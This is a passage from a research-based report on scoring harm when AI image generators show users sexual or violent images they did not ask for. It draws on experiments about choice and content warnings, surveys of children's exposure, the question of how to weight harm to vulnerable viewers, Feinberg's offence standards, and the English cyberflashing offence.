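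Victoria Bridgland, who led the diary study, thinks that warnings create a "forbidden fruit" effect. The diaries can't show this because they don't measure how many people would have looked without a warning. Some of the curiosity exists even without one. In *Choosing the negative*, participants preferred pictures of people facing death, violence or harm over neutral pictures.

The screens do prevent some exposure. In the self-paced study in *A nervous wait*, participants uncovered an average of 71% of the negative pictures they came to, leaving 29% covered that a feed without screens would have shown them. Even if the wording of a warning deters few people, a cover that stays in place until someone removes it spares the minority who don't want to look.

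Uncovering a picture out of curiosity can count as consent if the person knows roughly what it shows, but many warnings are too vague to tell them. Someone who taps through a notice about "sensitive content" might expect a surgical scar and see a beheading. Specific descriptions seem to have little downside. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that briefly describing a picture didn't make people more distressed by the warning screen or the picture.

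An AI system makes exposure much more voluntary if it covers a possibly disturbing image, describes it and lets the user decide whether to look. A general notice that outputs may be offensive does not have this effect. Evaluators should not assume that either kind of warning makes the image less upsetting to someone who looks, so a warning is a reason to change the score for consent but should leave the score for severity about the same.

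### The same picture, chosen or imposed

The most direct evidence for a consent weight comes from experiments that show people the same picture twice, once after they choose it and once without a choice. *The regulatory effect of choice in Situation Selection* (Thuillard and Dan-Glauser, 2017) tested 65 students this way, letting them choose between two categories before some of the pictures. The unpleasant categories were spiders, snakes, mistreatment of animals and mistreatment of people. Each picture stayed on screen for eight seconds while the students moved a slider to show how they felt.

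On a scale from 0 to 100, students' negative feeling averaged 38.17 for chosen pictures and 40.47 for the same pictures when imposed. The effect was consistent across students (*p* < 0.001) but small. The physical measurements were less clear-cut, as the muscles used for frowning were slightly more active when students had chosen what they saw.

In *Efficiency of Illusory Choice Used as a Variant of Situation Selection*, Thuillard and Dan-Glauser (2020) repeated the experiment with 68 students and got averages of 37.29 and 40.31. This time the students were also told the category of the imposed pictures in advance, so forewarning can't explain the difference. Choice itself seems to make an unpleasant picture slightly easier to bear.

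In some trials, the researchers overrode the choice and showed a picture from the category the student had rejected. The relief from negative feeling then lasted only until about two seconds after the picture appeared. Of all the trials in these experiments, these most resemble an image generator ignoring a request, and a rejected picture felt no worse than an imposed one. But the students knew they would sometimes not get their choice, and both options were unpleasant, so someone who asks for a picnic and gets a corpse has more reason to feel shocked.

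A simple consent weight would be the ratio of the two averages:

40.47 / 38.17 ≈ 1.06 and 40.31 / 37.29 ≈ 1.08

On these figures, an imposed picture is 6 to 8% worse than a chosen one. This result is useful, but putting it straight into a metric would be a mistake. The students could choose between spiders and snakes but couldn't choose to see neither, so the experiments measured the value of a limited choice among people who had already agreed to take part. The pictures were mild compared with much of what moderators see, and the slider recorded only how the students felt during the first eight seconds. Consent may also matter morally even when it makes little difference to how people feel.

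*Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* used another design that separates choice from content. Some participants chose whether to see violent pictures, and others viewed pictures without choosing. But the researchers studied brain activity linked to wanting to look, and we can't tell from that how upset people were afterwards.

### Surprise and believed artificiality

The best evidence here on surprise is the study in *A nervous wait* in which pictures appeared automatically. It randomly assigned 220 people to see 20 unpleasant pictures with or without a warning screen before each one. Anxiety rose by similar amounts in both groups. This counts against the idea that knowing what is coming makes it less upsetting, but it's a weak test of surprise. The group without warnings had agreed to take part in a study, and after the first few unpleasant pictures they would have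 expected more. A better test would put a single disturbing picture in a long run of harmless ones, which is also closer to what happens to an AI user.

None of these experiments varied whether people believed that a picture was AI-generated, so they don't measure whether, or by how much, a user is less distressed when they know that the body on the screen never existed. There is some indirect reason to expect less distress, since instructions to think about a picture differently can reduce it, and "this isn't real" is one way to think about a picture differently. But the imaginary glass was also a plausible way to make pictures less upsetting, and it mostly failed.

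### What volunteers can and can't show

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Lewitzka and colleagues warned their participants about distressing content and let them withdraw at any time, as ethical research requires. Even an "imposed" picture was therefore part of a study that participants had agreed to join, and no ethical experiment can compare people who have consented with people who haven't. However, in PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, Bridgland said that taking part in a laboratory study is "inherently coercive", because volunteers may feel obliged to look at things they would skip at home.

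People who are easily upset can also decline to take part. Participants who chose blurred or greyscale pictures found their memories more distressing, and slightly more sensitive people might have declined the study. The average reactions in these experiments may therefore be milder than those of the general public, who don't agree beforehand to see an AI system's unwanted output.

The experiments also used a limited range of material. Lewitzka and colleagues used no videos or illegal material, and none of the experiments above set out to test unwanted sexual pictures. The experiments' results are most useful for scoring images of injury, violence and cruelty, and extending them to nudity or sexual violence is guesswork. Researchers can't show volunteers child sexual abuse material, so evidence about its effects on viewers has to come from people who have already seen it, such as moderators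 and police investigators.

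## Children, trauma survivors and other vulnerable viewers

The laboratory experiments left out children and probably many of the adults who would react worst, the viewers an evaluator has most reason to worry about. A viewer who sees more disturbing material isn't necessarily more vulnerable to it. Surveys of young people are fairly good at measuring what they see and when they first see it, but much worse at measuring who is hurt by it.

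### First exposure and accidental exposure

Many children see online pornography before or early in their teens, often by accident. Common Sense Media's *Teens and Pornography* (2023), a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, found that they first saw it at age 12 on average, and that 15% had seen it at 10 or younger. Of all the teenagers, 58% had seen it accidentally and 44% on purpose. Only 73% had seen it at all, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), so at least 29% must have seen it both ways. Wolak and colleagues found a similar overlap in their 2005 survey.

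The 2026 American survey covered more than 1,300 teenagers and found little change in exposure. Trivedi reports for CNN that nearly 75% had seen pornography and almost half had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated.

The figures for England are similar. The Children's Commissioner's *Sex is kind of broken now* (2025) reports on an online survey of 1,020 people aged 16 to 21, run in May 2025. Seventy per cent had seen online pornography, at an average age of 13, and 27% had seen it by age 11. Fifty-nine per cent had come across it by accident, up from 38% in 2023, and 35% had sought it out. It isn't clear whether the 59% refers to everyone surveyed or only to those who had seen pornography. If it refers to everyone, about 84% of those who had seen pornography had seen some by accident. The respondents turned 11 between about 2015 and 2020, so the 27% figure reflects exposure in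 those years or earlier.

Some groups of children saw pornography earlier than others. By age 11, 36% of those with special educational needs had seen it, compared with 23% of those without. So had 34% of those with a social worker, compared with 24% of those without, and 40% of those with both a physical and a mental disability, compared with 22% of those with neither. The Children's Commissioner calls these children vulnerable, which is reasonable if it means they are more likely to be exposed, but the figures don't show that a given picture upsets them more.

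Respondents who had seen pornography by age 11 had lower average self-esteem than those who first saw it later (3.52 against 3.81). The Commissioner treats this difference as an effect of early exposure. The difference could just as well reflect poverty, disability or trouble at home, since children who had received free school meals, were disabled or had a social worker tended to see pornography earlier.

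A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* puts the share of under-18s who have had unwanted sexual exposure online much lower, at about 20%. Its definition mentions pop-up windows and spam emails, so the figure may describe an earlier internet better than the current one.

### How many were upset

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports children's exposure and upset separately. It compares two surveys of 11- to 17-year-olds, one before new child safety duties took effect in July 2025 and one about four months after. In the second, 24% of children said they had seen something inappropriate online in the past four weeks that made them feel upset, scared or uncomfortable, down from 29%. But when researchers showed the children a list of types of harmful content, 73% recalled seeing at least one, compared with 70% in the first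 survey. Twenty-four per cent had seen violent content and 11% had seen pornography.

Exposure and upset therefore didn't rise and fall together. Ofcom suggests that children may be seeing less of the worst material, but warns that they may misremember what they saw and how they felt. They could also be getting used to it. The list included bullying and dangerous stunts, so we can't tell how many of the upset children had seen a sexual or violent image.

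Children rarely sought out the harmful content they saw. Of those who answered follow-up questions about it, 1% said they had found it by searching and 35% said they had been scrolling through a feed. Some children presumably didn't want to admit to searching, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

The best data on children's reactions to sexual images come from EU Kids Online (2020), which surveyed 9- to 16-year-olds in 19 countries. In the countries that asked about sexual images, an average of 33% of children had seen one in the past year, whether online, on television or in print. The last time they saw one, 44% of these children felt neither happy nor upset, 19% felt happy, 16% felt a little upset and 22% felt fairly or very upset. This suggests that about 7% of all the children (22% of 33%) were fairly or very upset by the last sexual image they saw.

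Girls and younger children reacted more negatively. On average, 51% of girls who had seen a sexual image were at least a little upset, compared with 26% of boys. The figure was 49% among 9- to 11-year-olds and 25% among 15- to 16-year-olds. But the survey didn't separate images children had looked for from images they hadn't, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference could affect how children reacted. If boys and older teenagers more often sought out the images, some of the gap is due to consent rather than vulnerability.

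Evidence on violent images is more limited. The 2020 survey asked how often children saw gory pictures but not how they felt afterwards. EU Kids Online (2026), a newer survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16, found that 40% had encountered gory or violent images. It also found that 23% had been bothered or upset by something online in the past month, up from 7% in 2020.

Some of this large rise may come from changes in the survey. LSE's *EU Kids Online 2020 finds more risk to children online* (2020) quotes the main 2020 question, which asked about the past year, so the 7% presumably comes from a follow-up question. The countries surveyed also changed. France, Germany, Lithuania and Russia dropped out and four others joined, according to the list in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hate speech, loss of control over AI and privacy* (2026). More children are probably upset by things online than in 2020, but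 the rise may be smaller than it appears, and the survey doesn't attribute it to images.

*Reactions to Unsolicited Violent, and Sexual, Explicit Media Content* compares the two kinds of image more directly, by asking people about unsolicited content that friends or contacts shared on social media. Most found such content disturbing, particularly when it was violent. Men and women both rated violent content as disturbing, whether or not they had received it before. This gives some reason to expect that gore upsets a wider range of people than nudity does, and that having seen it before offers limited protection.

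### Teenagers who were sent sexual images

Two British studies asked teenagers about cyberflashing. Ringrose and Regehr (2024), in *Cyberflashing is now a criminal offense*, describe interviews with 144 teenagers in 2019 and a survey of 336 young people during the 2020 lockdown. Three quarters of the girls interviewed had received unwanted images or videos of male genitals. In the survey, 37% of girls had been sent an unwanted sexual image, and 80% of these girls, or about 30% of all the girls surveyed, said it disgusted them.

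The 75% doesn't estimate the share of British girls who have been cyberflashed, because it comes from qualitative interviews. Researchers use these to learn how something happens and what it is like, so they don't need a representative sample. A few schools or friendship groups where the practice was common could raise the figure a lot. The later survey found half the rate, even though "sexual image" covers more than male genitals. The 37% isn't a firm national estimate either, since 336 people is a small sample and lockdown had changed how teenagers spent their time.

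The interviews are more useful for what the girls said about senders. They found pictures from strangers upsetting but felt able to block or ignore them. A picture from a boy at the same school was much worse. "You see them every day," a 13-year-old said, "and it just reminds you". Some boys also sent a picture to pressure a girl into sending one back. Neither problem arises when an image generator produces an unrequested nude.

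Only 17% of the young people in the survey had reported cyberflashing to a platform, 5% had told their parents and 2% had told their school. An AI company that judged harm to teenagers by counting complaints would miss most of it.

### Prior trauma, mental illness and victimisation

Some trauma survivors are likely to react more strongly than other viewers, because intense distress at reminders of the event is a symptom of PTSD. For someone who has PTSD after a rape, a generated picture of a rape could trigger that distress. But the reaction depends on whether the picture resembles the person's own trauma. The same person might react to a picture of a car crash much as anyone else would, so a single weight for "trauma survivors" would be too low for some images and too high for most.

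There is little direct evidence about ordinary viewers. The most useful figure comes from the Boston Marathon research, where people who had been directly exposed to 9/11 scored 4.9 points higher on acute stress. This is consistent with earlier trauma making people more sensitive, though they may have been more sensitive to the new attack rather than to the footage.

The evidence is weaker still for previous sexual victimisation. The link that Marcotte and her colleagues found between past advances and negative reactions is ambiguous. Research from the same European project found that adolescents who receive unwanted sexual messages are also more likely to have been victimised online in other ways. The project includes *Young people's experiences with sexual messages online*, which covers 12,611 adolescents in 18 countries. Unwanted images therefore often reach people who have already been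 mistreated, but this overlap doesn't show that those people react more strongly to each image.

Mental illness could increase or reduce the harm of seeing such imagery. In *Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents*, Lebedíková, Mýlek and colleagues (2022) discuss a suggestion that poor mental health makes adolescents easier to harm, but also note that some may use pornography to cope with stress. They knew of no earlier study that had identified which adolescents feel upset or happy after seeing explicit material. Coping habits may also matter, since avoidance was associated with distress among the moderators Spence and DeMarco studied.

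Vulnerable people may not protect themselves by looking away. In the Australian diary study of content warnings, people with more psychological symptoms didn't look away, and Americans with more experience of violence were more likely to have watched a beheading video.

It is very plausible that a picture resembling someone's own trauma hurts them more than it hurts other people. The claim that trauma or mental illness makes people more sensitive to disturbing images in general has much less support.

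### A higher average or a few severe reactions

A group can be more vulnerable because all its members are slightly more distressed than ordinary viewers, or because a few are much more distressed. Suppose ordinary viewers rate their distress at an image as 2 out of 10. In one vulnerable group, all 100 people rate it 2.8. In another, 90 people rate it 2 and the other ten rate it 10. Both groups average 2.8, so an evaluator who compared averages would weight each group's distress at 1.4 times that of ordinary viewers. The evaluator would miss that the image badly hurts a tenth of the second group and nobody in the first.

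A multiplier suits the first group because every member is affected a little more. For the second group, the evaluator needs to report how many people react severely, and perhaps how severely. Multiplying everyone's score by 1.4 would overstate the harm to 90 people and greatly understate it for ten.

Real groups probably fall between these extremes. Even a modest shift in the average can produce many more severe reactions, and how many more depends on where the evaluator sets the cut-off. The table assumes that reactions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that the vulnerable group's average is half a standard deviation higher.

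| Cut-off, above the ordinary average | Ordinary viewers beyond it | Vulnerable viewers beyond it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

The same difference between the groups could therefore justify a ratio of about 2 or nearly 5, depending on what counts as severe. A ratio quoted without that definition is not very informative.

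Averaging children's reactions to sexual images can hide the fact that some were upset. In the European figures, nearly a fifth of the children felt happy and slightly more than a fifth were fairly or very upset. If researchers scored happiness as the opposite of upset, the two groups would largely cancel out and the average child would look almost unaffected.

### Estimating a ratio

None of these studies yields a ratio that an evaluator could use. The European survey comes closest. Girls were about twice as likely as boys to be upset by sexual images (51 / 26 ≈ 2.0), and the youngest children about twice as likely as the oldest (49 / 25 ≈ 2.0). These ratios don't justify a weight of 2 for girls or the youngest children, because the groups may have seen different pictures, some children had looked for them, and the ratios compare how likely children were to be upset, not how upset they were.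 The gap between girls and boys also ranged from 15 percentage points in Lithuania to 38 in Switzerland, so the ratio between them wouldn't carry over well from one country to another.

A different problem with the Boston result is that the apparent size of the vulnerability depends on where the scale starts. The average acute stress score was 43.4. If people with direct exposure to 9/11 averaged 4.9 points more than that, the ratio would be about 48.3 / 43.4 ≈ 1.1. But a person with no symptoms scores 30, and subtracting 30 from both averages gives 18.3 / 13.4 ≈ 1.4.

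A better ratio would compare how much harm the image *adds* in each group:

ratio = (V₁ − V₀) / (O₁ − O₀)

Here *V* is the average symptom score of vulnerable people and *O* that of others, with 1 for those who saw the image and 0 for those who didn't. Suppose depressed people average 14 if they saw it and 12 if they didn't, while others average 5 and 3. The image added two points in both groups, so the true ratio is 1, but comparing only the people who saw it gives 14 / 5 = 2.8. Any survey of only exposed people, conducted only once, can produce this error.

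To estimate the ratio properly, researchers would need to:

1. measure trauma history and mental health before the exposure, so that people's reactions don't colour their answers;
2. compare people who saw the same images for reasons unrelated to their own tastes or fears;
3. include vulnerable and other people who saw nothing;
4. follow everyone for at least a few weeks and publish the full range of reactions as well as the averages.

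If 2% of ordinary viewers and 4% of vulnerable viewers had a severe reaction, a study would need about 1,140 exposed people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ofcom's second survey had 1,625 children, but only about 180 of them had seen pornography in the past four weeks.

Adult trauma survivors have taken part in experiments on content warnings, so a study of adults seems feasible. Researchers could not ethically assign children to see pornography or gore, so to study children they would have to rely on accidents such as the Instagram error of February 2025.

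### Stereotyping and overblocking

Some people will object, with some justification, that a vulnerability weight stereotypes the groups it is meant to protect. In the European survey, half the girls who had seen a sexual image weren't upset by it, while a quarter of the boys who had seen one were, so a system that assumed girls were fragile and boys weren't would be wrong about many children of both sexes. A disabled adult might reasonably resent an image generator that refused her request for a nude image because a survey had found that disabled children see pornography early.

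Overblocking is a related worry. LSE's article on the 2020 European survey argues that protecting children from every risk limits their opportunities online and leaves them less resilient. The survey report adds that some children look at sexual images to answer questions about puberty, their bodies or their sexual identity. The Children's Commissioner says no child should see pornography at all. These positions conflict less than they seem, because the survey counted any obviously sexual image, even simple nakedness, and a diagram for a biology lesson isn't pornography.

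Overblocking mostly harms people who asked for something. A user who wanted a picnic scene loses nothing if the system never adds a nude to it. But users do lose something when a developer prevents unwanted nudes by refusing harmless prompts, or by blocking the material a teenager needs to learn how to check for testicular cancer. Evaluators can watch for this by also testing such requests and reporting how often the system refuses them.

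Evaluators can also look for severe reactions without labelling any user. They could collect the sexual and violent images that a system returns for benign prompts, show them to a panel of consenting adults that includes survivors of several kinds of trauma, and publish the share of the panel that reacts severely to each type of image. If pictures of strangled women caused severe reactions in 5% of the panel and pictures of topless sunbathers in almost none, the developer would know to eliminate the pictures of strangled women first. It could do this for all users without guessing who had been assaulted.

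This approach works less well for children, who can't be on the panel and who may need stricter defaults than adults. To apply those defaults, a system has to know or estimate a user's age, which also labels the user, though less intrusively than a trauma history would. The panel would probably also underestimate severe reactions among adults, because the survivors most at risk of them are the least likely to volunteer.

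## Consent and avoidability in ethics and law

Many lawyers and philosophers think that consent matters beyond its effect on distress, because people are entitled to decide for themselves what sexual material they see. That effect was small in the laboratory, where students found imposed pictures only slightly more unpleasant than the same pictures when they had chosen them. An evaluator who counted only distress could therefore almost ignore consent.

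### Two views of missing consent

On what might be called the distress view, lack of consent matters only because it makes people feel worse. An unrequested nude may shock someone more than one she asked for, and that extra shock is the only moral difference between them. On the autonomy view, showing someone sexual material without her consent wrongs her even if she feels no distress, because it makes a decision about her sexual life for her.

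The law professor Clare McGlynn takes the autonomy view in *Cyberflashing offence and Online Safety Bill* (2022), a letter to a parliamentary committee. McGlynn considers sending a genital picture without consent wrong in itself, even if it does not harm a particular recipient. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a philosophy dissertation, similarly defines offence in general as failing to treat others with due consideration or respect, rather than as causing them mental distress.

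Suppose a woman asks an image generator for a picnic scene and gets a nude, but isn't bothered and closes it. Something bad has happened to her on the autonomy view, but not on the distress view. McGlynn suspects that some women aren't bothered only because they get so many of these pictures. If so, a score based only on reported distress could improve as unwanted pictures became more common.

The autonomy view is harder to apply to a machine's mistake, because a generator that adds a nude to a picnic scene has no attitude to anyone's wishes, whereas a man who sends a stranger a picture of his penis disregards hers. In an example from a draft by the American Law Institute (2015), a body of lawyers that writes influential summaries of American law, a man on the subway means to tap a woman on the shoulder but touches her breast because the train lurches. Under the draft, he isn't liable for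 offensive battery (unlawful touching that offends someone's dignity). We might judge him differently if he had known that the train always lurches at that bend. A developer whose own tests show unrequested nudes has roughly that kind of knowledge, so if anyone has wronged the woman who asked for a picnic scene, it is the developer.

Suppose a man asks for a realistic battlefield for a horror game, gets exactly that, and has nightmares about it for a month. On the autonomy view, nobody has wronged him. But his nightmares are as bad as anyone else's, and people who hold the autonomy view can accept this because they can count harms as well as wrongs. On the distress view, the nightmares count in full, and his consent matters only if it made them milder.

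The two views agree more often than these cases suggest. An evaluator usually scores an image without knowing who will see it, so even someone who cares only about distress would have to judge by how typical users react. They would therefore count the picnic nude against the system. The views differ mainly over sexual material that hardly anyone minds. The autonomy view also applies less clearly to gore. People have a strong claim to control their sexual lives, but a claim never to see an injury would be much harder to defend.

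The two cases are a good reason to record wrongs and harms separately. If an evaluator only multiplies distress by a number for consent, the woman who shrugs off an image she didn't agree to see scores zero, whatever the number is. If the number for consensual viewing is zero, the man's nightmares also score zero. *A critical analysis of the Law Commission's proposed cyberflashing offence* (Wang, 2023) similarly argues that the Commission, which drafted the English offence, seems to have conflated wrong with harm and had only anecdotes to show the harm. Surveys of recipients are better evidence than anecdotes, but they mostly cover immediate distress, so the criticism still has some force.

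### Feinberg's standards

In *Offense to Others* (1985), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed when the state may ban conduct merely because it offends people. He asked readers to imagine riding a bus while other passengers do disgusting, shocking or embarrassing things. The rider must either put up with them or get off and be late. Feinberg proposed weighing the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct, and gave several standards for judging seriousness.

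For Feinberg, the magnitude of an offence depends on its intensity, duration and extent. Extent means how common it is to be offended by such a thing, not how many people see it. He applied these standards to the typical reaction to a type of conduct, so one woman's indifference wouldn't make an unrequested nude less serious. Such a nude is probably a moderate offence, since many people would dislike it but few would think about it for long. A photorealistic picture of a mutilated child would upset nearly everyone intensely. The duration of that offence should include any intrusive memories, which may last much longer than the few seconds the picture is on the screen.

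Reasonable avoidability is about how hard it is for people to escape offensive material. An offensive book is a mild case because anyone can leave it closed. A user who asks an image generator for a picnic and gets a sexual or violent image can close the window, but only after seeing an image she had no reason to expect. The only sure way to avoid another is to stop using the generator, which is a small sacrifice for someone making a birthday card and a large one for an illustrator who depends on it for work. The generator could make avoidance easier for both by covering doubtful images and describing them.

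Feinberg gave no weight to offence that people had voluntarily risked. Someone who tries ten times to get a nude past a filter has accepted the risk of seeing one, but not the risk of seeing an image of rape. Someone who asks for a picture of a picnic hasn't accepted either risk merely because everyone knows that generators make mistakes. Pedestrians know that some drivers are drunk, but they don't consent to being hit when they cross the road. If knowing about a defect counted as consent to it, a developer could excuse any fault by publicising it.

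The last standard gives less weight to offense that stems from unusual susceptibility. Without it, the most easily offended person could decide what everyone else may do. American tort law has a similar limit. Under the American Law Institute's draft, a contact is offensive only if it offends a *reasonable* sense of dignity.

Feinberg's standard gives less weight to reactions that most people wouldn't have, which seems to conflict with the case for giving vulnerable people extra protection. If a picture of a strangling gives a survivor of domestic violence a panic attack, her reaction would count for less under Feinberg's standard but for more under a vulnerability weight.

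Feinberg meant the discount to protect the freedom of people whose conduct the state might ban. That purpose resolves much of the conflict, because nobody loses any freedom when a generator stops adding strangled women to harmless pictures. Refusing a horror writer who asks for such a picture does limit the writer's freedom, and the survivor's likely reaction shouldn't settle the matter. An evaluator can therefore drop the discount for unrequested images and keep it when deciding what adults may request.

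Feinberg also meant the discount for unusual sensitivity to apply to offence, not injury. Under the "thin skull" rule in English and American tort law, someone who wrongfully injures a person with an unusually fragile skull must pay for the whole injury. A panic attack is closer to an injury than to offence. Children and survivors of sexual violence are also too common to count as unusual.

The discount is still useful for reactions that are truly idiosyncratic. If one person can't bear to look at dogs, an evaluator shouldn't score every image of a dog as a violation.

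### What the cyberflashing offence requires

Section 66A of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force in England and Wales since 31 January 2024, makes it a crime to intentionally send or give someone a photograph or film of any person's genitals in either of two situations:

1. The sender intends the recipient to see the genitals and to feel alarm, distress or humiliation.
2. The sender does it for sexual gratification and is reckless as to whether the recipient will feel alarm, distress or humiliation.

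The offence carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. It comes from *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), a report by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. The Commission explains recklessness as taking a known risk when it is unreasonable to do so.

The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the recipient felt anything. The Law Commission wanted the offence to reflect how blameworthy the sender was at the moment of sending, when the crime is complete. A man who sends a picture to frighten a woman commits the offence even if she laughs at it. He doesn't commit it if he sends the picture purely as a joke, convinced that she will find it funny, even if it terrifies her.

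The offence covers AI-generated pictures that a person sends, provided they look like photographs or film. The Law Commission had first proposed covering only pictures of the sender's own genitals, but changed its mind partly because deepfakes could make it impossible to prove whose genitals a picture showed. Consultees also persuaded it that the harm was the same whether or not the genitals were the sender's.

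However, an evaluator couldn't simply borrow the offence's definition of the content. It excludes gore, and even a sexual assault if no genitals are visible, but covers a photograph of a crowded nudist beach. The Law Commission asked why the law should treat genitals differently from other sexual content. It thought there might well be a very good answer, but it hadn't consulted on the question and made no finding.

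Parliament has since strengthened the duties of online services without changing the test for senders. Regulations made in 2025 require platforms to take proactive steps against cyberflashing, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cyberflashing as Priority Illegal Content*. In July 2026, the College of Policing's guidance for police, *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*, still described the offence in terms of the sender's purpose.

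### The case for consent and the case for intent

McGlynn wanted a cyberflashing offence based on consent, with defences for a sender who had a reasonable excuse or reasonably believed the recipient consented. McGlynn (2023) argues in *Cyberflashing and the Online Safety Bill* that the harm to women doesn't depend on the sender's motive, and that a sender can easily stay within the law by asking first. A motive requirement also makes prosecution harder, because the police need evidence of what the sender was thinking, and he can claim he meant it as a joke or thought she would like it.

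The motives men report give this argument some support. McGlynn's letter cites a study in which 77% of men who had sent such pictures hoped to get nudes in return or to meet up, 18% did it for sexual gratification, and 15% wanted power or control or to cause distress. But some men evidently gave several reasons, since the percentages add up to more than 100, and ministers thought hoping for nudes or sex would count as seeking sexual gratification. McGlynn replies that delayed gratification is harder to prove, and that some young men want the nudes as trophies to show their friends.

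The Law Commission accepted that cyberflashing infringes sexual autonomy but gave several reasons for requiring more than a lack of consent:

- When a message is unexpected, the recipient has had no chance to consider whether to consent. Asking about consent afterwards may only establish whether she liked the picture.
- The offence would cover too much, such as someone sending a friend a photograph of themselves, fully clothed, on a busy nudist beach.
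- It could make sex offenders of people who had merely misjudged a joke or an advance, and the young would be especially at risk.
- Relying on prosecutors to drop harmless cases isn't a sufficient safeguard.

Ministers gave similar reasons in June 2022, as Dawood (2022), in *Over-criminalising is a concern*, reports.

McGlynn's best reply is that the Law Commission was inconsistent. It recommended a test with no motive requirement for the offence of sharing an intimate picture of somebody without their consent, and was willing to rely on prosecutors' discretion. Parliament adopted a consent test for that offence in section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. The Law Commission's defence is that sharing someone's intimate picture also violates their bodily privacy, which cyberflashing doesn't. This difference between the person depicted and the recipient is real, and could justify a lighter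 sentence for cyberflashing, but it is a much weaker reason for not making the recipient's consent the test.

McGlynn's answer to the beach example only partly works. Under a consent test, an accidental nude in the background wouldn't be a crime, but someone who had noticed the naked sunbathers would have to ask before sending the picture. The risk to teenagers is also serious, because a conviction for a sexual offence can affect the rest of their lives. As a fallback, McGlynn proposed to Parliament an additional form of the offence that wouldn't require proof of sexual gratification. The sender would have to be reckless about causing alarm, distress or humiliation, and the recipient would have to feel it. A man who sent a picture as a joke would be guilty if he knew it might well frighten the recipient and it did, but not if she shrugged it off or he was convinced she would find it funny.

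An evaluator can mostly set aside the worry about criminalising people, because scoring an image as unconsented doesn't put anyone in prison or on a register. The main drawback of an overly broad test is that it makes the score less informative.

### Applying the two tests to a model's output

The table applies each test to five invented cases in which someone sees a picture that includes genitals. The intent column uses the English offence, and the consent column records only whether the recipient agreed to see the picture.

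| Case | Intent test | Consent test |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends it to scare a woman, and she laughs | Offence | No consent |
| An acquaintance sends it as a joke, sure that she will enjoy it, and it frightens her | No offence | No consent |
| A generator returns it to an adult who asked for it | No relevant intent | Consent |
| A generator returns it to an adult who asked for a picnic | No relevant intent | No consent |
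| A generator returns it to a child who asked for a picnic | No relevant intent | No consent |

The intent test gives the same result for all three generator cases, so it can't distinguish an image that an adult asked for from one that a child came across by accident. The offence requires that a person send the picture for a particular purpose. An image generator isn't a legal person and gets no sexual gratification from its output. Even if some AI systems have intentions of a sort, evaluators have no agreed way to detect an intention to humiliate someone.

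One could look for a human's intent instead, much as UK online safety law does. When a platform judges whether a bot's content is illegal, it considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This works well if a man programs a bot to send penis pictures to women. It doesn't help in the picnic case, because the user wanted a picnic scene and the developer presumably wanted the system to produce one. A developer who knew about the fault may have been reckless, but recklessness alone isn't enough for the English offence.

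To apply a consent test, an evaluator needs to know what the user agreed to see and what the image shows. The prompt, settings and image usually provide enough evidence. When they don't, as with a prompt about a woman kneeling in front of a man, the evaluator can record the case as unclear.

The Law Commission's point about unexpected messages also poses a problem for generated pictures, because no user agrees in advance to every detail. A user who asks for a picnic hasn't consented to the particular tree in the background, but a tree doesn't require consent. The evaluator only has to check for consent when an image contains sexual or violent material, by asking whether the user had agreed to material of that kind.

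### What counts as consent in an AI product

Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* discusses three of the kinds of consent that lawyers distinguish. Actual consent is a person's real willingness. Apparent consent is what others may reasonably infer from their words or behaviour. Hypothetical consent is what the person would have agreed to if asked. An evaluator can't observe actual consent, so in practice they have to decide which of a user's actions make it reasonable to infer agreement.

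A specific request is the best evidence of consent. It covers what the user asked for and whatever usually comes with it. Someone who asks for a nude in the style of a Renaissance painting has little reason to object to bare breasts, but hasn't agreed to a rape scene, even though Renaissance painters produced some. Users can also withdraw consent. If someone asks a companion chatbot to flirt and then tells it to stop, the earlier request no longer covers the next picture.

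An adult setting is weaker evidence of what a user wants, and how much it covers depends on its wording. A life-drawing teacher who turns on "allow nudity" to get the pictures she asks for may not want nudes in her holiday cards. A mode labelled "show me explicit images" is much closer to a standing request, at least for ordinary nudity and sex. Either counts only if the current user turned it on. A setting that is on by default, or that a partner chose on a shared account, is no evidence of what this user wants.

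A minister worried that a consent test would criminalise men on dating apps where exchanging penis pictures was normal. McGlynn responded that Grindr, one such app, requires users to get consent before sending them. Choosing a place where sexual pictures are common does not mean agreeing to each one, and the same is true of choosing a generator with few restrictions.

Terms of service are very poor evidence of consent to see an image. Most people don't read them, and users must accept them to use the product at all. If a clause about "potentially offensive outputs" counted as consent, a developer could reduce its rate of involuntary exposure to zero by adding that clause, without changing any images. Such a clause may affect whether a user can sue, but an evaluator should give it no weight.

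Age confirmation establishes only whether a user is old enough to consent. An adult who proves her age and then asks for a picture of a picnic hasn't consented to sexual or violent imagery. Age matters most when the user requests such imagery. If a 12-year-old asks for pornography, the exposure isn't accidental, but an evaluator shouldn't treat the request as an adult's consent and exclude the case from the score. A box that says "I am over 18" is weak evidence even of age, because a child can tick it.

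The standard case for acting on hypothetical consent is a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient in an emergency, when asking is impossible and waiting would be dangerous. Neither condition holds when an AI product generates a picture, because the developer can have the product ask the user first and wait safely for an answer. Developers may still be tempted to rely on hypothetical consent, particularly when a product remembers what its users like. For example, a system might add nudity to a picture a man asks for because he has requested nudity on most evenings this month.

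## Sexual and violent output that AI users did not request

An image generator can add sexual content to a harmless request because of the pictures it was trained on, even if it stores nothing about the user's tastes. In a post about DALL·E 2, which it previewed in 2022, OpenAI explained that it had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. Without this step, the model might have produced such pictures in response to innocent prompts.

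### Leading prompts and DALL·E 3

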